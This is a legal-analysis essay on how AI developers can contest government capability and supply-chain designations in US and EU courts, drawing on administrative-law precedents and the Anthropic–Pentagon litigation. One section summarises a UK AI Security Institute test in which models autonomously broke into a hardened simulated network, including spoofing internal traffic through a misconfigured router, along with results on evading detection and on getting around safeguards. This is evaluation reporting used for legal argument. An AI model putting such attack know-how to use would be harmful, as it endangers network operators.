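A developer that never sees the secret evidence can still challenge the agency's explanation. American courts require the agency to connect the facts it found with the choice it made, and to defend the decision on the reasons it gave at the time. EU courts require reasons that let the developer defend itself and a judge review the decision.

The leading American case on how an agency must connect the facts to its decision is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A federal agency had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because carmakers planned to install belts that people could detach. The Supreme Court found this arbitrary because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone, and a problem with the belts was no reason to drop airbags too. Under *State Farm*, a decision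 also fails if the agency's explanation contradicts the evidence.

*SEC v. Chenery* (1943) established that a court may uphold an agency's order only on the reasons the agency gave for it. The Securities and Exchange Commission had barred a utility company's managers from profiting on shares they bought during the company's reorganization, citing old court decisions on managers' duties. The Supreme Court thought those decisions did not support the order and refused to uphold it on any other ground. The commission then reached the same result relying on its own experience with reorganizations, and the Court upheld it in 1947. A developer that wins under *Chenery* may likewise face the same designation again if the agency gives better reasons for it.

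In the EU, the duty to give reasons comes from Article 296 of the Treaty and Article 41 of the Charter. The reasons need not cover every fact, and judges read them in context, which includes what the company learned during the procedure. But the company should normally receive them with the decision, and the Commission can't produce them for the first time in court.

*Elf Aquitaine v Commission* (2011) is relevant to AI providers because it concerned the reasons the Commission must give when it rejects arguments against a presumption. The Commission had fined the oil company for its subsidiary's part in a cartel, on the presumption that a parent controls a subsidiary it owns almost entirely. Elf Aquitaine submitted detailed arguments that the subsidiary had acted on its own. The Court of Justice found that the Commission had answered with little more than repeated assertions and denials,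 and annulled the decision against the parent. The AI Act's compute threshold also creates a presumption. If a provider submitted detailed arguments that its video generator poses no systemic risk, a one-line rejection could be challenged on the same ground.

### MetLife and the abandoned guidance

The Financial Stability Oversight Council gave MetLife far more procedure than Anthropic received from the Pentagon. The council told MetLife in July 2013 that the company was under review, met its representatives 12 times, accepted more than 21,000 pages of material and held a hearing. In December 2014 the council voted 9 to 1 to designate MetLife and gave it an explanation of about 300 pages. Judge Rosemary Collyer still rescinded the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016).

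The council's 2012 guidance sorted its analysis into six categories. Three, including size, measured how much damage a company's distress would do to others. The other three, including debt and existing regulation, measured how vulnerable the company was to distress. In MetLife's case the council used all six to measure damage and never assessed how likely MetLife was to become distressed. An agency may change its policy, but under *FCC v. Fox* (2009) it must show that it knows it is doing so and give good reasons. The council insisted, even at oral argument, that it had changed nothing, so it could hardly meet that requirement.

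The council had also promised to find a threat only if the harm would be severe enough to significantly damage the broader economy. In the designation, it added up how much others could lose if MetLife failed, without estimating how much they would lose. For example, it said that holders of $30.6 billion in one kind of MetLife-backed security "could sustain losses." The council refused to subtract $48.7 billion for collateral, arguing that a rush to sell the collateral could push down prices and hurt other investors, but it didn't estimate that effect either. Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction."

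An agency regulating AI could easily make the same mistake. It might show that a model finds flaws in hospital software, count the hospitals that use the software, and conclude that attacks "could" follow, without asking how much the model adds to what attackers can already do. Safeguards raise much the same issue as collateral. The agency may have good reasons to measure a model's abilities without its safeguards, but it has to explain how that measurement bears on the harm described in the statute.

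Collyer also faulted the council for refusing to consider what designation would cost MetLife. She relied on *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency directed to regulate where "appropriate and necessary" could not ignore cost. The financial statute required the council to consider any other "risk-related factors" it deemed appropriate, and MetLife had argued that billions of dollars in new costs could make it more vulnerable. This part of the ruling would be the hardest for an AI developer to use, because compliance costs can weaken an insurer but don't make a model better at hacking. The developer would need a statute with broader wording.

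The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Brief for Appellant* argued that the judge had misconstrued the guidance and that the statute did not require the council to consider MetLife's costs. The D.C. Circuit heard the case in October 2016. After the change of administration, the two sides agreed to end the appeal, and the court dismissed it in January 2018 without ruling on these issues. The judge's ruling therefore freed MetLife from its designation but does not bind other judges.

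In 2019 the council adopted guidance under which it would assess a company's likelihood of distress and the costs and benefits of designation before designating it. It dropped both steps in 2023, this time openly and with an explanation, as *Fox* requires. A developer can therefore hold an agency to its published method only until the agency openly adopts another. The thresholds under Executive Order 14409 are unpublished, so a developer might be unable to tell whether officials had followed their method.

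### DJI and the redacted reason

The drone maker DJI lost its due-process claim but won its challenge to the Pentagon's explanation. The Secretary's report on why DJI was a Chinese military company had a section headed "DJI Contributes to the Chinese Defense Industrial Base," but the department blacked out everything under that heading in DJI's copy. The trial judge had access to the full version but saw no need to read it, and upheld the finding using the government's briefs and other parts of the report.

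On August 14, 2026, the D.C. Circuit held that this violated *Chenery*. The hidden reason might have had nothing to do with the facts the government's lawyers were now emphasizing. DJI's lawyer, Derek Shaffer, said in an interview in *Litigators of the Week* (Todd, 2026) that he had deliberately not offered his own definition of "contributing" and had insisted that the government supply one. That was a sound tactic because, under *Chenery*, a court cannot choose the agency's definition for it.

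The appeals court sent the case back so that the trial judge could read the classified pages and decide whether they support the finding. The judge may also decide whether DJI or its lawyers can see any of them. Meanwhile, DJI remains on the list. It could still lose on an explanation it never reads, because *Chenery* requires a reason that the agency actually gave and the court can examine, but not one that the company can answer. The EU rule in *Kadi II* is stricter, since the authority had to give Kadi reasons specific enough for him to answer.

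DJI's other arguments failed, including its challenge to the finding that it received Chinese government assistance. The department had based that finding on a news article about DJI's recognition as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers," which, according to the article, receive subsidies and tax breaks. The judges accepted the inference that DJI was getting them. DJI denied in its brief that it had ever received assistance through the program, but a lawyer's assertion could not rebut the evidence. A developer that disputes a test should therefore submit its own logs and sworn statements to the agency, if it gets the chance, rather than save the denial for court.

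DJI also asked why the department had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which it said had the same recognition. The court replied that the department did not have to investigate every similar company before listing one. It said that cases in which an agency had already taken a position on a similar company were different. An AI developer would therefore have a weak argument if it complained only that nobody had tested its rivals. It would have a better argument if the agency had tested two models the same way, got the same results and cleared only one.

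### WuXi AppTec and three factual errors

A 2024 amendment requires the Pentagon to publish a justification for each company on the unclassified list. In June 2026, the Pentagon published one sentence on WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for drugmakers. It stated that WuXi was indirectly owned by the agency that holds China's state companies, and indirectly affiliated with China's defense-science agency and army. Chief Judge James Boasberg blocked the designation on August 7 after finding all three claims factually deficient, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

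The department based its ownership claim on a web posting that gave the figure 5.32 percent. It read this as the share of WuXi held by a fund of AVIC, a state-owned aerospace group, but the figure was the share of the fund's portfolio invested in WuXi. The fund held about $200,000 of WuXi stock, or 0.001 percent of the company, so the department had overstated the stake roughly five-thousandfold. To link WuXi to the defense-science agency, the department cited a list of approved drug studies in which WuXi appeared only as an outside laboratory. Its evidence of a link to the army was a single study at a military hospital, in which the applicant was a European drug company and a WuXi subsidiary served as the outside laboratory.

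WuXi could probably have corrected these mistakes in a short letter. Capability findings are prone to similar mistakes, such as confusing the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts with the share of all its attempts that succeed.

The ruling is preliminary. Boasberg held that WuXi was likely to win on this claim, and barred enforcement while the case continues because customers had already canceled, paused or redirected work. He left the department free to list WuXi again if its justification "accurately describes the evidence and reasonably explains why that evidence satisfies the statute." This would also be a good standard for an agency that designates AI developers.

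### What a capability decision should state

Neither American nor EU law specifies in detail what a capability decision must contain. The list below combines what these courts found missing with what a reader needs to judge a test.

1. **The model.** Give the exact version and the dates of the test, and state whether customers use the same version.

2. **The legal criterion.** Quote it and define its vague terms, such as "substantial help." If the agency has changed an earlier definition, it should say so and explain why.

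3. **The test and its conditions.** These include the task, the tools, the number of attempts, the time and money allowed, any human help, and anything that went wrong.

4. **The safeguards.** State which were on or off and why that setting fits the criterion. A law about what a model could do if stolen calls for a different setting from a law about what the public can get from it.

5. **The comparison group.** A score shows what a model adds only beside the scores of earlier models, rival models, or people with ordinary tools.

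6. **The uncertainty.** Include the statistical error, doubts about whether the result would hold outside the test, and any evidence that points the other way.

7. **The step from the result to the criterion.** MetLife's regulator left this out when it listed exposures but projected no losses.

8. **The developer's objections and the answers to them.** The answers should deal with the evidence the developer sent. *Elf Aquitaine* shows the risk of merely contradicting it.

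If the statute also requires the agency to consider milder measures, the decision should name those the agency considered. Secretary Hegseth's determination against Anthropic did not do this. A gap in one item will not always invalidate the decision. American judges uphold a poorly written decision if they can still follow the agency's reasoning, and a European court may take some of the context from earlier correspondence.

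### The list applied to a British cyber test

On December 1, 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published test results of the kind that a cyber designation might rest on. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help. It was a research report, not a designation, and placed no legal duty on OpenAI, but a regulator could be tempted to copy its findings into a decision.

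*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range (a practice network built to be attacked). The models started on a machine with network access but no login credentials. They had to recover the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the main administrator account in the research domain. The designers had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished.

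| Item | What the institute disclosed | What a designation would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, tested November 10–13; GPT-6 Astra | Whether the released versions have the same abilities |
| Legal criterion | None; support for OpenAI's own "Critical" rating | The statutory test |
| Conditions | No human help, internet access or active defenders; a setup error gave extra access | What difference the error made |
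| Safeguards | Off | Why that setting fits the law |
| Comparison group | GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt | Human attackers and other companies' models |
| Uncertainty | One small network; possibly better results with more resources | How far the result carries over to real networks |
| From result to criterion | An argument about OpenAI's threshold | An argument about the law's threshold |
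| Objections and answers | None, since nobody was deciding a case | OpenAI's evidence and the regulator's replies |

The test dates come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

The setup error would be the developer's best argument. A misconfigured router let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. OpenAI counts a model as "Critical" if, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from end to end. If a statute used the same words, the developer could fairly argue that the models had skipped the start of the attack. A regulator could reply that real intruders often start with a foothold, such as one gained with a stolen password, and that the rest of the attack was the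 hard part. A better reply would be to fix the router and repeat the test. Twelve more runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost only about $2,000 in model usage. The institute already plans to test outside and inside starts separately, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The developer could also object that the range had automated protection but nobody watching for intruders. A security team would have a good deal of time to notice a 15-hour attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives this objection some support. In its evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 51 percent, so the new model was apparently no better at hiding, although it was better at breaking in. The regulator might answer that many organizations have no one on watch at night. That would be a good answer if the legal test is whether a model endangers ordinary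 businesses, but a weak one if the test is whether it endangers well-defended power grids.

The test ran with safeguards off, so it measured what the models can do, not what the public can get them to do. OpenAI reports that when it tested attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The regulator could point out that attackers can try again and that OpenAI gives approved security users a more permissive version. The developer could reply that it monitors accounts and that a long attack needs many successful requests. Neither side can settle this with the Zero Energy results, so a regulator whose statute concerns public access would need a second test with the safeguards on.

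Some objections can be settled only by checking the logs. The institute had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects some login secrets in a computer's memory, because it did not work well in the simulation. A developer could object that this made it easier to steal a password hash. The regulator could reply that Credential Guard does not protect the central account database, where the target hash was stored. But a model might have used other secrets from memory to reach the database, so the regulator should check each run for that. The network's software also lacked the latest patches, so the regulator should check whether any run exploited a flaw that those patches fix.

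The 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible, at the 95 percent level, with a true success rate as low as 78 percent against this network, because 0.78 multiplied by itself 12 times is about 0.05. Even 78 percent is very high, so a developer would gain little by disputing the score. A stronger argument is that all 12 runs attacked the same network, which had no cloud systems or real users. The institute treats its result as a floor on the models' abilities, since more time or better tools might improve it. That is reasonable for the tested network, but the result does not establish a minimum success rate against other networks.

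A regulator would also have to address Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." The institute reached a different result with the same model. The two evaluators may have used different targets or defined "hardened" differently, or the setup error may explain part of the gap. A designation that cited only the British result would omit important evidence, and the developer could raise the omission under *State Farm*. Here, though, OpenAI would have trouble contesting the conclusion, because it had itself rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" two weeks before the institute published.

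## Challenging a designation in US courts

A developer that finds a gap in an agency's explanation has to challenge the explanation in the right court, sometimes within weeks. A win may still come too late to help the model in dispute. Anthropic announced its Mythos model on April 7, 2026, five weeks after the Defense Department designated the company. The first final ruling on the designation came more than four months after that announcement.

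### Which court, and by when

If the statute behind a designation does not specify a court, the developer sues in a federal district court under the Administrative Procedure Act, normally within six years, though Congress often sets a shorter deadline. A company designated by the Financial Stability Oversight Council has 30 days to sue in a district court, as MetLife did. For supply-chain exclusions under section 4713, *Judicial review procedures* (govinfo) gives the supplier 60 days from notice to petition the D.C. Circuit and bars all other review.

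*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed in the D.C. Circuit and in California five days after the notice because neither court could review both designations. According to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the older statute but held that they did not control the newer one. An agency that cites two statutes can therefore force a developer to win two separate cases.

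The D.C. Circuit treats a petition as "incurably premature" if the same party still has a request for reconsideration pending at the agency. The safe course is to petition the court before the deadline and again after the agency answers. The Pentagon refused to reconsider on June 3, and by June 18 Anthropic had filed a second petition, which the court joined to the first.

A developer that sues mainly over a canceled contract may end up in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government. Preliminary injunctions are not readily available there, according to a Lawfare article on federal funding cuts. A developer that needs a quick order should therefore challenge the finding and its effect on future business, and leave the lost contract for a separate claim.

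### When a finding is final

The Administrative Procedure Act generally allows review only of final agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences, such as determining rights or obligations. That case concerned a wildlife agency's opinion on how an irrigation project would affect two endangered fish species. The opinion was formally advice to the agency running the project, but the Supreme Court held it final because it changed the legal conditions under which that agency could operate.

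On the same reasoning, a government laboratory's report on an AI model would be final agency action if the law required another agency to act on it. The NSA's determination that a model is a "covered frontier model" probably fails the second half of the finality test, because Executive Order 14409 attaches no legal consequence to it. That would change if Commerce began requiring an export license for every model on the NSA's list.

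A preliminary finding is usually not final enough to challenge in court. In *FTC v. Standard Oil* (1980), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not sue over a complaint stating that the Federal Trade Commission had "reason to believe" they had broken the law. The expense of answering the complaint did not make it final. For the same reason, a developer could not sue over a letter proposing to designate its model.

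Once the agency has designated the model, however, the developer can probably challenge the designation in court without first breaking the rules and being fined. In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), a company wanted to mine peat in Minnesota, and the Corps formally determined that the land contained protected waters. The company could sue at once, because the determination exposed it to penalties if it mined without a permit. This matters for Representative Moran's bill because the bill promises a hearing only before a penalty, which could come long after the designation.

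An announcement on social media can also be final. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), the government argued that Secretary Hegseth could not have meant his post forbidding military contractors to deal with Anthropic, because he had no power to issue such an order. Judge Lin answered that the post came from the head of the department, took effect immediately and contained the words "This decision is final." The department could also enforce it quietly by choosing other contractors. She reasoned that if a lack of authority made an action unreviewable, courts could never stop officials from exceeding their authority.

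She did not decide whether another part of the post, which directed the department to designate Anthropic, was final by itself, calling that question a "close call". She found that eight of the agencies that had followed the President's instruction, including Treasury and State, had issued final orders to end their use of Claude. Five others, including NASA and Commerce, had taken steps to comply, but the record did not show that they had reached a final decision. A developer should therefore keep evidence of what each agency did, since a suspended account may not be enough to prove a final decision.

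A case can also become moot, meaning that a ruling would no longer make a practical difference. When the Pentagon listed Hesai again in June 2026, the D.C. Circuit still ruled on the 2024 listing, because that listing might continue to affect the company's reputation and the department might skip the hearing again. A developer whose old model has left the market could make both arguments. If an agency withdraws a designation within weeks, as Commerce withdrew its June letter to Anthropic, the developer can invoke an exception for actions that end before a court can review them and are likely to happen to it again.

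### When Congress has barred review

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 rules out an ordinary challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a developer that receives a letter like the one to Anthropic can bring only two kinds of claim.

Courts can hear constitutional claims unless Congress has clearly barred them, and the export statute does not expressly bar them. The Supreme Court set that rule in *Webster v. Doe* (1988), in which a CIA employee challenged a dismissal that courts could not review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A developer could argue that Commerce took its existing customer contracts without a hearing, or punished it for its opinions. It could also invoke *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. That precedent would fit a developer that publishes code better than one that sells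 access to a chatbot.

The other claim is that the official acted wholly outside the statute. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), Commerce had restricted exports to a Chinese textile company it accused of using forced labor. The company argued that the Act did not allow restrictions on human-rights grounds. The D.C. Circuit refused a preliminary injunction because the company could not sue under the Administrative Procedure Act and so had to show that Commerce had violated a clear and specific command. In a 2025 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court described a similarly narrow test as close to a "Hail Mary pass."

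The *Esquel* standard makes the best legal objection to the June letter much less useful. The objection is that someone who only types questions into a chatbot receives no export. Under ordinary review, a judge who found this reading better than Commerce's would rule for the developer, but under *Esquel* the developer would lose even if Commerce's reading was wrong, as long as it was arguable.

Suing over a presidential order is difficult because the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the President. Anthropic lost completely on only one claim before Judge Lin, that the President had no power to tell every agency to stop using Claude. She held that exceeding a statute does not by itself violate the Constitution, and that Anthropic had not shown that the President lacked constitutional authority. She could still stop the agencies from carrying out the order, because it violated the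 First and Fifth Amendments.

### How closely the court looks

Courts decide for themselves what a statute means. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by letting it define a term, and the court then checks that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion.

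Courts are much more reluctant to overturn an agency's scientific predictions than its findings of fact. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had assumed, for licensing purposes, that buried nuclear waste would release no radioactivity. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption, saying that judges must generally be "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions in its own field at the frontiers of science, as opposed to "simple findings of fact." The commission had openly discussed the uncertainty and made cautious assumptions elsewhere that might offset it.

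Suppose a statute covers any model that "can materially increase a malicious user's ability to cause mass casualties," and an agency applies it to the model that scored 68 percent on virology questions, compared with 60 percent for specialists. The dispute would divide roughly as follows.

| Words in the statute | What the parties dispute | Whose judgment counts most |
|---|---|---|
| "can" | Whether the law means the model with its safeguards or without them | The court's |
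| "materially increase" | Whether the comparison is with a search engine, other models or a specialist | The court's |
| "materially increase" | Whether the testers scored the answers correctly | The agency's, if the evidence supports it |
| "a malicious user's ability" | Which groups might try, and with what resources | The agency's, with extra deference on national security |
| "to cause mass casualties" | Whether good written answers would lead to success in a laboratory | The agency's, under *Baltimore Gas* |

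Whether a model has a "dangerous capability" is partly a legal question and partly a scientific one, but the agency will want to present it as entirely scientific. The developer should start with the meaning of the statute's words. If the judge decides that "can" refers to the model as released to the public, a test with the safeguards off may not support the designation, however expert the testers were. But if the statute covered any model that "the Secretary determines" to be dangerous, the court would have less to decide. Representative Moran's bill comes close to this by letting Commerce set the thresholds.

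The two Anthropic rulings show that independent judgment does not necessarily favor the developer. The D.C. Circuit majority interpreted "manipulate" for itself and read it broadly. According to CCIA, the majority then gave the department "more deference" on questions involving national security assessments. The government asked Judge Lin for the same deference, arguing that it had special expertise in predicting supply-chain risk. She replied that even the greatest deference could not help the government when nothing in the record suggested that Anthropic would commit sabotage.

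### Evidence from outside the record

A developer will often want to give the court evidence the agency never saw, such as an engineer's explanation of why a test went wrong. Courts usually refuse it because they are reviewing the agency's decision rather than making a new one. Judge Lin, however, admitted outside evidence for three purposes.

The judge considered sworn statements on the constitutional claims because those claims did not depend only on the agency's record. She also used a statement by Anthropic's head of public-sector work as technical background, because the original record did not explain how Claude was deployed and tested. The government objected that Anthropic should have sent the statement to the department instead, but Anthropic had learned the basis for the designation only after it sued. The government had itself added two statements that Under Secretary Michael wrote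 after the decision.

Finally, Lin admitted Michael's "very close" email about the contract as evidence that the official reasons were a pretext. Courts normally look beyond the record for such evidence only if the record already contains strong signs of pretext, as this one did. She added that neither the email nor the technical statement was essential to her conclusion.

The D.C. Circuit allows outside evidence only under narrow exceptions, mainly if the agency left out documents that hurt its case, if the court needs background to see whether the agency considered the relevant factors, or if the agency explained too little for the court to review its decision. The supply-chain statute (text at govinfo) defines the record as the information that the official "relied upon," which could leave out an evaluation that the official read and ignored. A developer that knows of such an evaluation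 should ask the court to order the agency to produce it.

A test conducted after the agency's decision is the hardest evidence to get admitted. The developer may be able to use it to explain how allowing five attempts raises a score, but not to prove that the agency should have decided differently.

### Interim relief

Because a case takes months, a developer will usually ask the court to suspend the designation in the meantime. The court considers whether the developer is likely to win, whether it will suffer harm that a later victory cannot repair, whether suspension would harm others, and whether suspension is in the public interest. When the opposing party is the government, courts treat the last two factors as one.

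On March 11, 2026, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a stay, which would have temporarily suspended the designation. The court refused four weeks later. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because the company could not recover lost revenue from the government even if it won. This helps other developers, because courts often treat lost money as repairable. But the judges were unsure how large the loss was. They quoted Dario Amodei's public assurance that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and a message telling employees that Anthropic was second in the app store. A company seeking a stay therefore has to reassure its customers without undermining its own evidence of harm.

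The court also treated the lack of a hearing as a financial matter, reasoning that Anthropic wanted a hearing only to keep profitable contracts. In August, by contrast, Judge Lin held that the loss of constitutional rights is irreparable in itself.

The D.C. Circuit refused to grant a stay. It weighed what it called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the military obtains AI during a war, and found that the balance favored the government. It did not assess who was likely to win. Judge Henderson, who later voted for Anthropic, sat on the panel, and the order records no dissent. The court did not decide whether the supply-chain statute allows a stay. It expedited the case and heard argument on May 19, less than six weeks after the refusal.

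Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26, seventeen days after Anthropic sued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* raised the question of how her order fit with the D.C. Circuit's. The orders concerned different designations, so both could stand. Lin's injunction also expressly left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by lawful means, whereas the D.C. Circuit thought a stay would force the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier. A developer should therefore request a narrow order that states what the government may still do.

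In a capability case, the government would argue that the model itself is dangerous. The developer could offer to keep the weights private, leave every safeguard on and sell only to vetted customers until the court rules. This offer would not satisfy a judge who thinks the safeguards are weak, but it would give the court an option between a complete ban and an unrestricted release.

### What each remedy is worth

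A court that finds a designation unlawful normally sets it aside (vacatur). The designation then has no effect, although the agency may start again and correct its errors. An injunction goes further by forbidding officials from taking certain actions, and a court can punish them for contempt if they disobey. Under *Monsanto v. Geertson* (2010), a court should not add an injunction if vacatur is enough. Judge Lin thought vacatur was not enough for Anthropic because it would not apply to the President's instruction or prevent further retaliation.

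The court can instead send the decision back and leave it in force, which is called remand without vacatur. Judges choose between the two remedies by weighing the seriousness of the errors against the disruption that setting the decision aside would cause. The government asked Lin for remand without vacatur. She refused because Anthropic had won on the substance as well as the procedure, and because the government had not shown any harm from more than five months under her preliminary injunction. A preliminary injunction can help a developer obtain a better final remedy.

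The D.C. Circuit gave Hesai only a remand, following its Iranian cases, in which it had left designations in place for reasons of foreign policy and security. The court reasoned that Hesai's appearance on the 2026 list weakened the security argument for keeping the 2024 listing but also made removing that listing less valuable. Although Hesai won its case, it was still on the list more than 30 months after the Pentagon first listed it.

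A remand can also take a long time. The People's Mojahedin won its case in July 2010, but almost two years later the State Department had still not made a new decision. In June 2012 the D.C. Circuit gave the Secretary four months to act and said it would otherwise set the designation aside itself. The department removed the group from the list that September. A developer that expects a remand should ask the court to set a deadline in the original judgment.

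Suppose a new model would earn $2 million a day for 180 days, until its successor replaces it. A designation stops all sales on the first day, and the developer sues at once. The table uses the times from Anthropic's two cases and assumes that sales recover immediately.

| Outcome | Day | Revenue saved, of $360 million |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary injunction, as in California | 17 | $326 million |
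| Final victory with vacatur, as fast as in California | 171 | $18 million |
| Final victory with vacatur, as fast as the D.C. Circuit's ruling | 200 | Nothing |
| Remand without vacatur | Any | Nothing until the agency changes its decision |

Real customers would return more slowly, so even the first figure is optimistic. Negotiation can be as quick as the fastest court order. Commerce withdrew its export controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days, sooner than the D.C. Circuit would have ruled on a stay at the pace it set in the spring.

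For the developer of such a short-lived model, a due-process claim may be less useful than it looks. It is often the easiest claim to prove after *Hesai*, but when a challenger to a security designation wins only on procedure, the D.C. Circuit tends to remand and leave the designation in force. A claim about the meaning of the statute is more likely to get the designation set aside.

A developer that wins its case late can still benefit when the agency examines its next model. If an appeals court decides that what a model "can" do means what it can do with safeguards on, or that the agency must show its test results before it acts, the agency has to follow that ruling in the next examination. A ruling that testers misread one score helps the developer only with the model they tested.

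## Challenging a designation in the EU courts

A developer can challenge an EU designation by asking the General Court in Luxembourg to annul the Commission's decision under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Because that court hears companies' challenges to Commission decisions, two courts can't reach opposite results about the same company, which is what happened with Anthropic outside the EU. But the developer needs a decision to challenge, and the AI Act classifies some models without one.

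### Which acts a developer can challenge

The EU courts review only acts that have binding legal effects and change the applicant's legal position. In *IBM v Commission* (1981), IBM asked the Court of Justice to annul the Commission's statement of objections in a competition case. The Court refused because the statement only opened an exchange in which IBM could still change the Commission's mind. IBM could raise any defects in it later, when it challenged the final decision.

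No court appears to have applied this test to Article 52 of the AI Act. A designation on the Commission's own initiative should pass it easily, because it gives a named provider new duties.

A provider should be able to sue when the Commission rejects its claim that its model is harmless, although the Commission has a better argument in this case. It could say that the rejection changed nothing because the model had belonged to the systemic-risk class since it met the conditions. But under Article 52(3), the model "shall be considered" to have systemic risk after the rejection, which removes the only way out of the class that the Act offers a provider above the threshold. EU courts also generally review a refusal if they could have reviewed the measure refused, and accepting the claim would have freed the provider from costly duties.

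A provider should be able to challenge a refusal to reassess its designation if it sent the Commission new evidence, for example that its model has fallen far behind the frontier. Courts do not review a letter that merely confirms an old decision, because otherwise anyone could restart an expired deadline by writing to the Commission. Even with new evidence, the provider might still lose, because the Commission "may" reassess but does not have to. If the Commission does reassess the model and keeps the designation, that is a new decision.

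When a model's training compute passes 10^25 operations and its provider raises no objection, the Commission makes no decision that a court could annul. A provider that doubts its model belongs in the systemic-risk class should submit arguments with its notification, partly to obtain a decision it can challenge in court. If the Commission does not reply, the provider can formally call on it to act under Article 265 TFEU. If the Commission still takes no position within two months of that request, the provider has another two months to sue it for failing to act.

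An alert from the scientific panel is probably not reviewable, since the Commission can disregard it. Preliminary findings before a fine are much like IBM's statement of objections. The General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, gave similar examples of acts that could not be challenged in its report on 2002, including a letter telling a complainant that the Commission's assessments were provisional and a worksheet in which the Commission reduced the quantities of bananas that the applicants said they had marketed. If officials recalculated a model's training compute in a worksheet and the new figure was over the threshold, the provider would probably have to wait for a decision that relied on that figure before challenging it.

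A provider can challenge some steps before a designation. Under its 2026 procedural regulation, the European Commission demands access to a model, or orders interim measures against it, by issuing a decision that binds the provider immediately.

### An indirect attack on the threshold

A developer can no longer ask the court to annul the compute threshold itself. The EU published the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) on July 12, 2024, and the deadline for a direct challenge passed that October. Even before then, a company would have had to show that the Act concerned it individually, which is very hard with a general law.

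Article 277 of the Treaty allows an indirect challenge, called the plea of illegality, in which a company that contests a decision in time may argue that the general rule behind it is unlawful. If the court agrees, it disregards the rule in that case and annuls the decision, but the rule remains in force for everyone else. The plea would fit a challenge to a rejection under Article 52(3), or to a fine for failing to notify, because both depend on the threshold. A provider whose model was designated below the threshold would have to attack the criteria in Annex XIII instead.

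A provider would most likely argue that the threshold is out of date. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. A provider could argue that a presumption meant for the most capable models now burdens many ordinary ones and is therefore disproportionate.

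This argument would probably fail. EU courts overturn legislation as disproportionate only if it is manifestly inappropriate to its aim, and they normally judge a measure on the facts at the time of its adoption. The provider can also rebut the presumption, and Article 51 tells the Commission to update the threshold when necessary. The provider would do better to use the same facts in its notification. A model far behind the most advanced ones arguably lacks the high-impact capabilities required for a systemic-risk classification, however much compute went into it.

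### Deadline, grounds and remedy

The provider has two months to challenge the decision, starting from the day it receives it. The rules of procedure of the General Court (2024) add ten days for distance, wherever the applicant is based. The day of receipt does not count, but weekends and court vacations do. If the period would end on a weekend or an official holiday, it runs to the end of the next working day.

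Suppose the Commission notifies a provider on Monday, February 8, 2027. The two-month filing period ends on April 8, and the ten-day extension ends on Sunday, April 18, which moves the deadline to Monday, April 19. The deadline follows Luxembourg time, so it falls at 3 p.m. in San Francisco. A lawyer qualified in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway must file the application.

The court can't extend this deadline, although it can excuse a delay caused by unforeseeable circumstances or force majeure. Talks with the Commission don't suspend the deadline. The provider also can't wait for a reassessment before suing, because it can't request one until six months after the designation.

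If a provider misses the deadline and the Commission later fines it for ignoring the extra duties, the provider can't contest the designation when challenging the fine, because the plea of illegality covers general rules and not a decision addressed to the provider. A provider whose model entered the class automatically, without any decision, could still argue when challenging the fine that the model never belonged there.

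Article 263 lists four grounds for annulment: lack of competence, breach of an essential procedural requirement, breach of the Treaties or of any rule of law relating to their application, and misuse of powers. Denying the developer a hearing or giving inadequate reasons would breach an essential procedural requirement. Misreading the AI Act, or making a finding unsupported by the tests, would be a breach of law.

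If the provider wins, the decision is void from the day the Commission adopted it, although the Commission may start again. In exceptional cases, the court can keep an annulled measure in force temporarily, as the Court of Justice did for up to three months in its first *Kadi* ruling in 2008.

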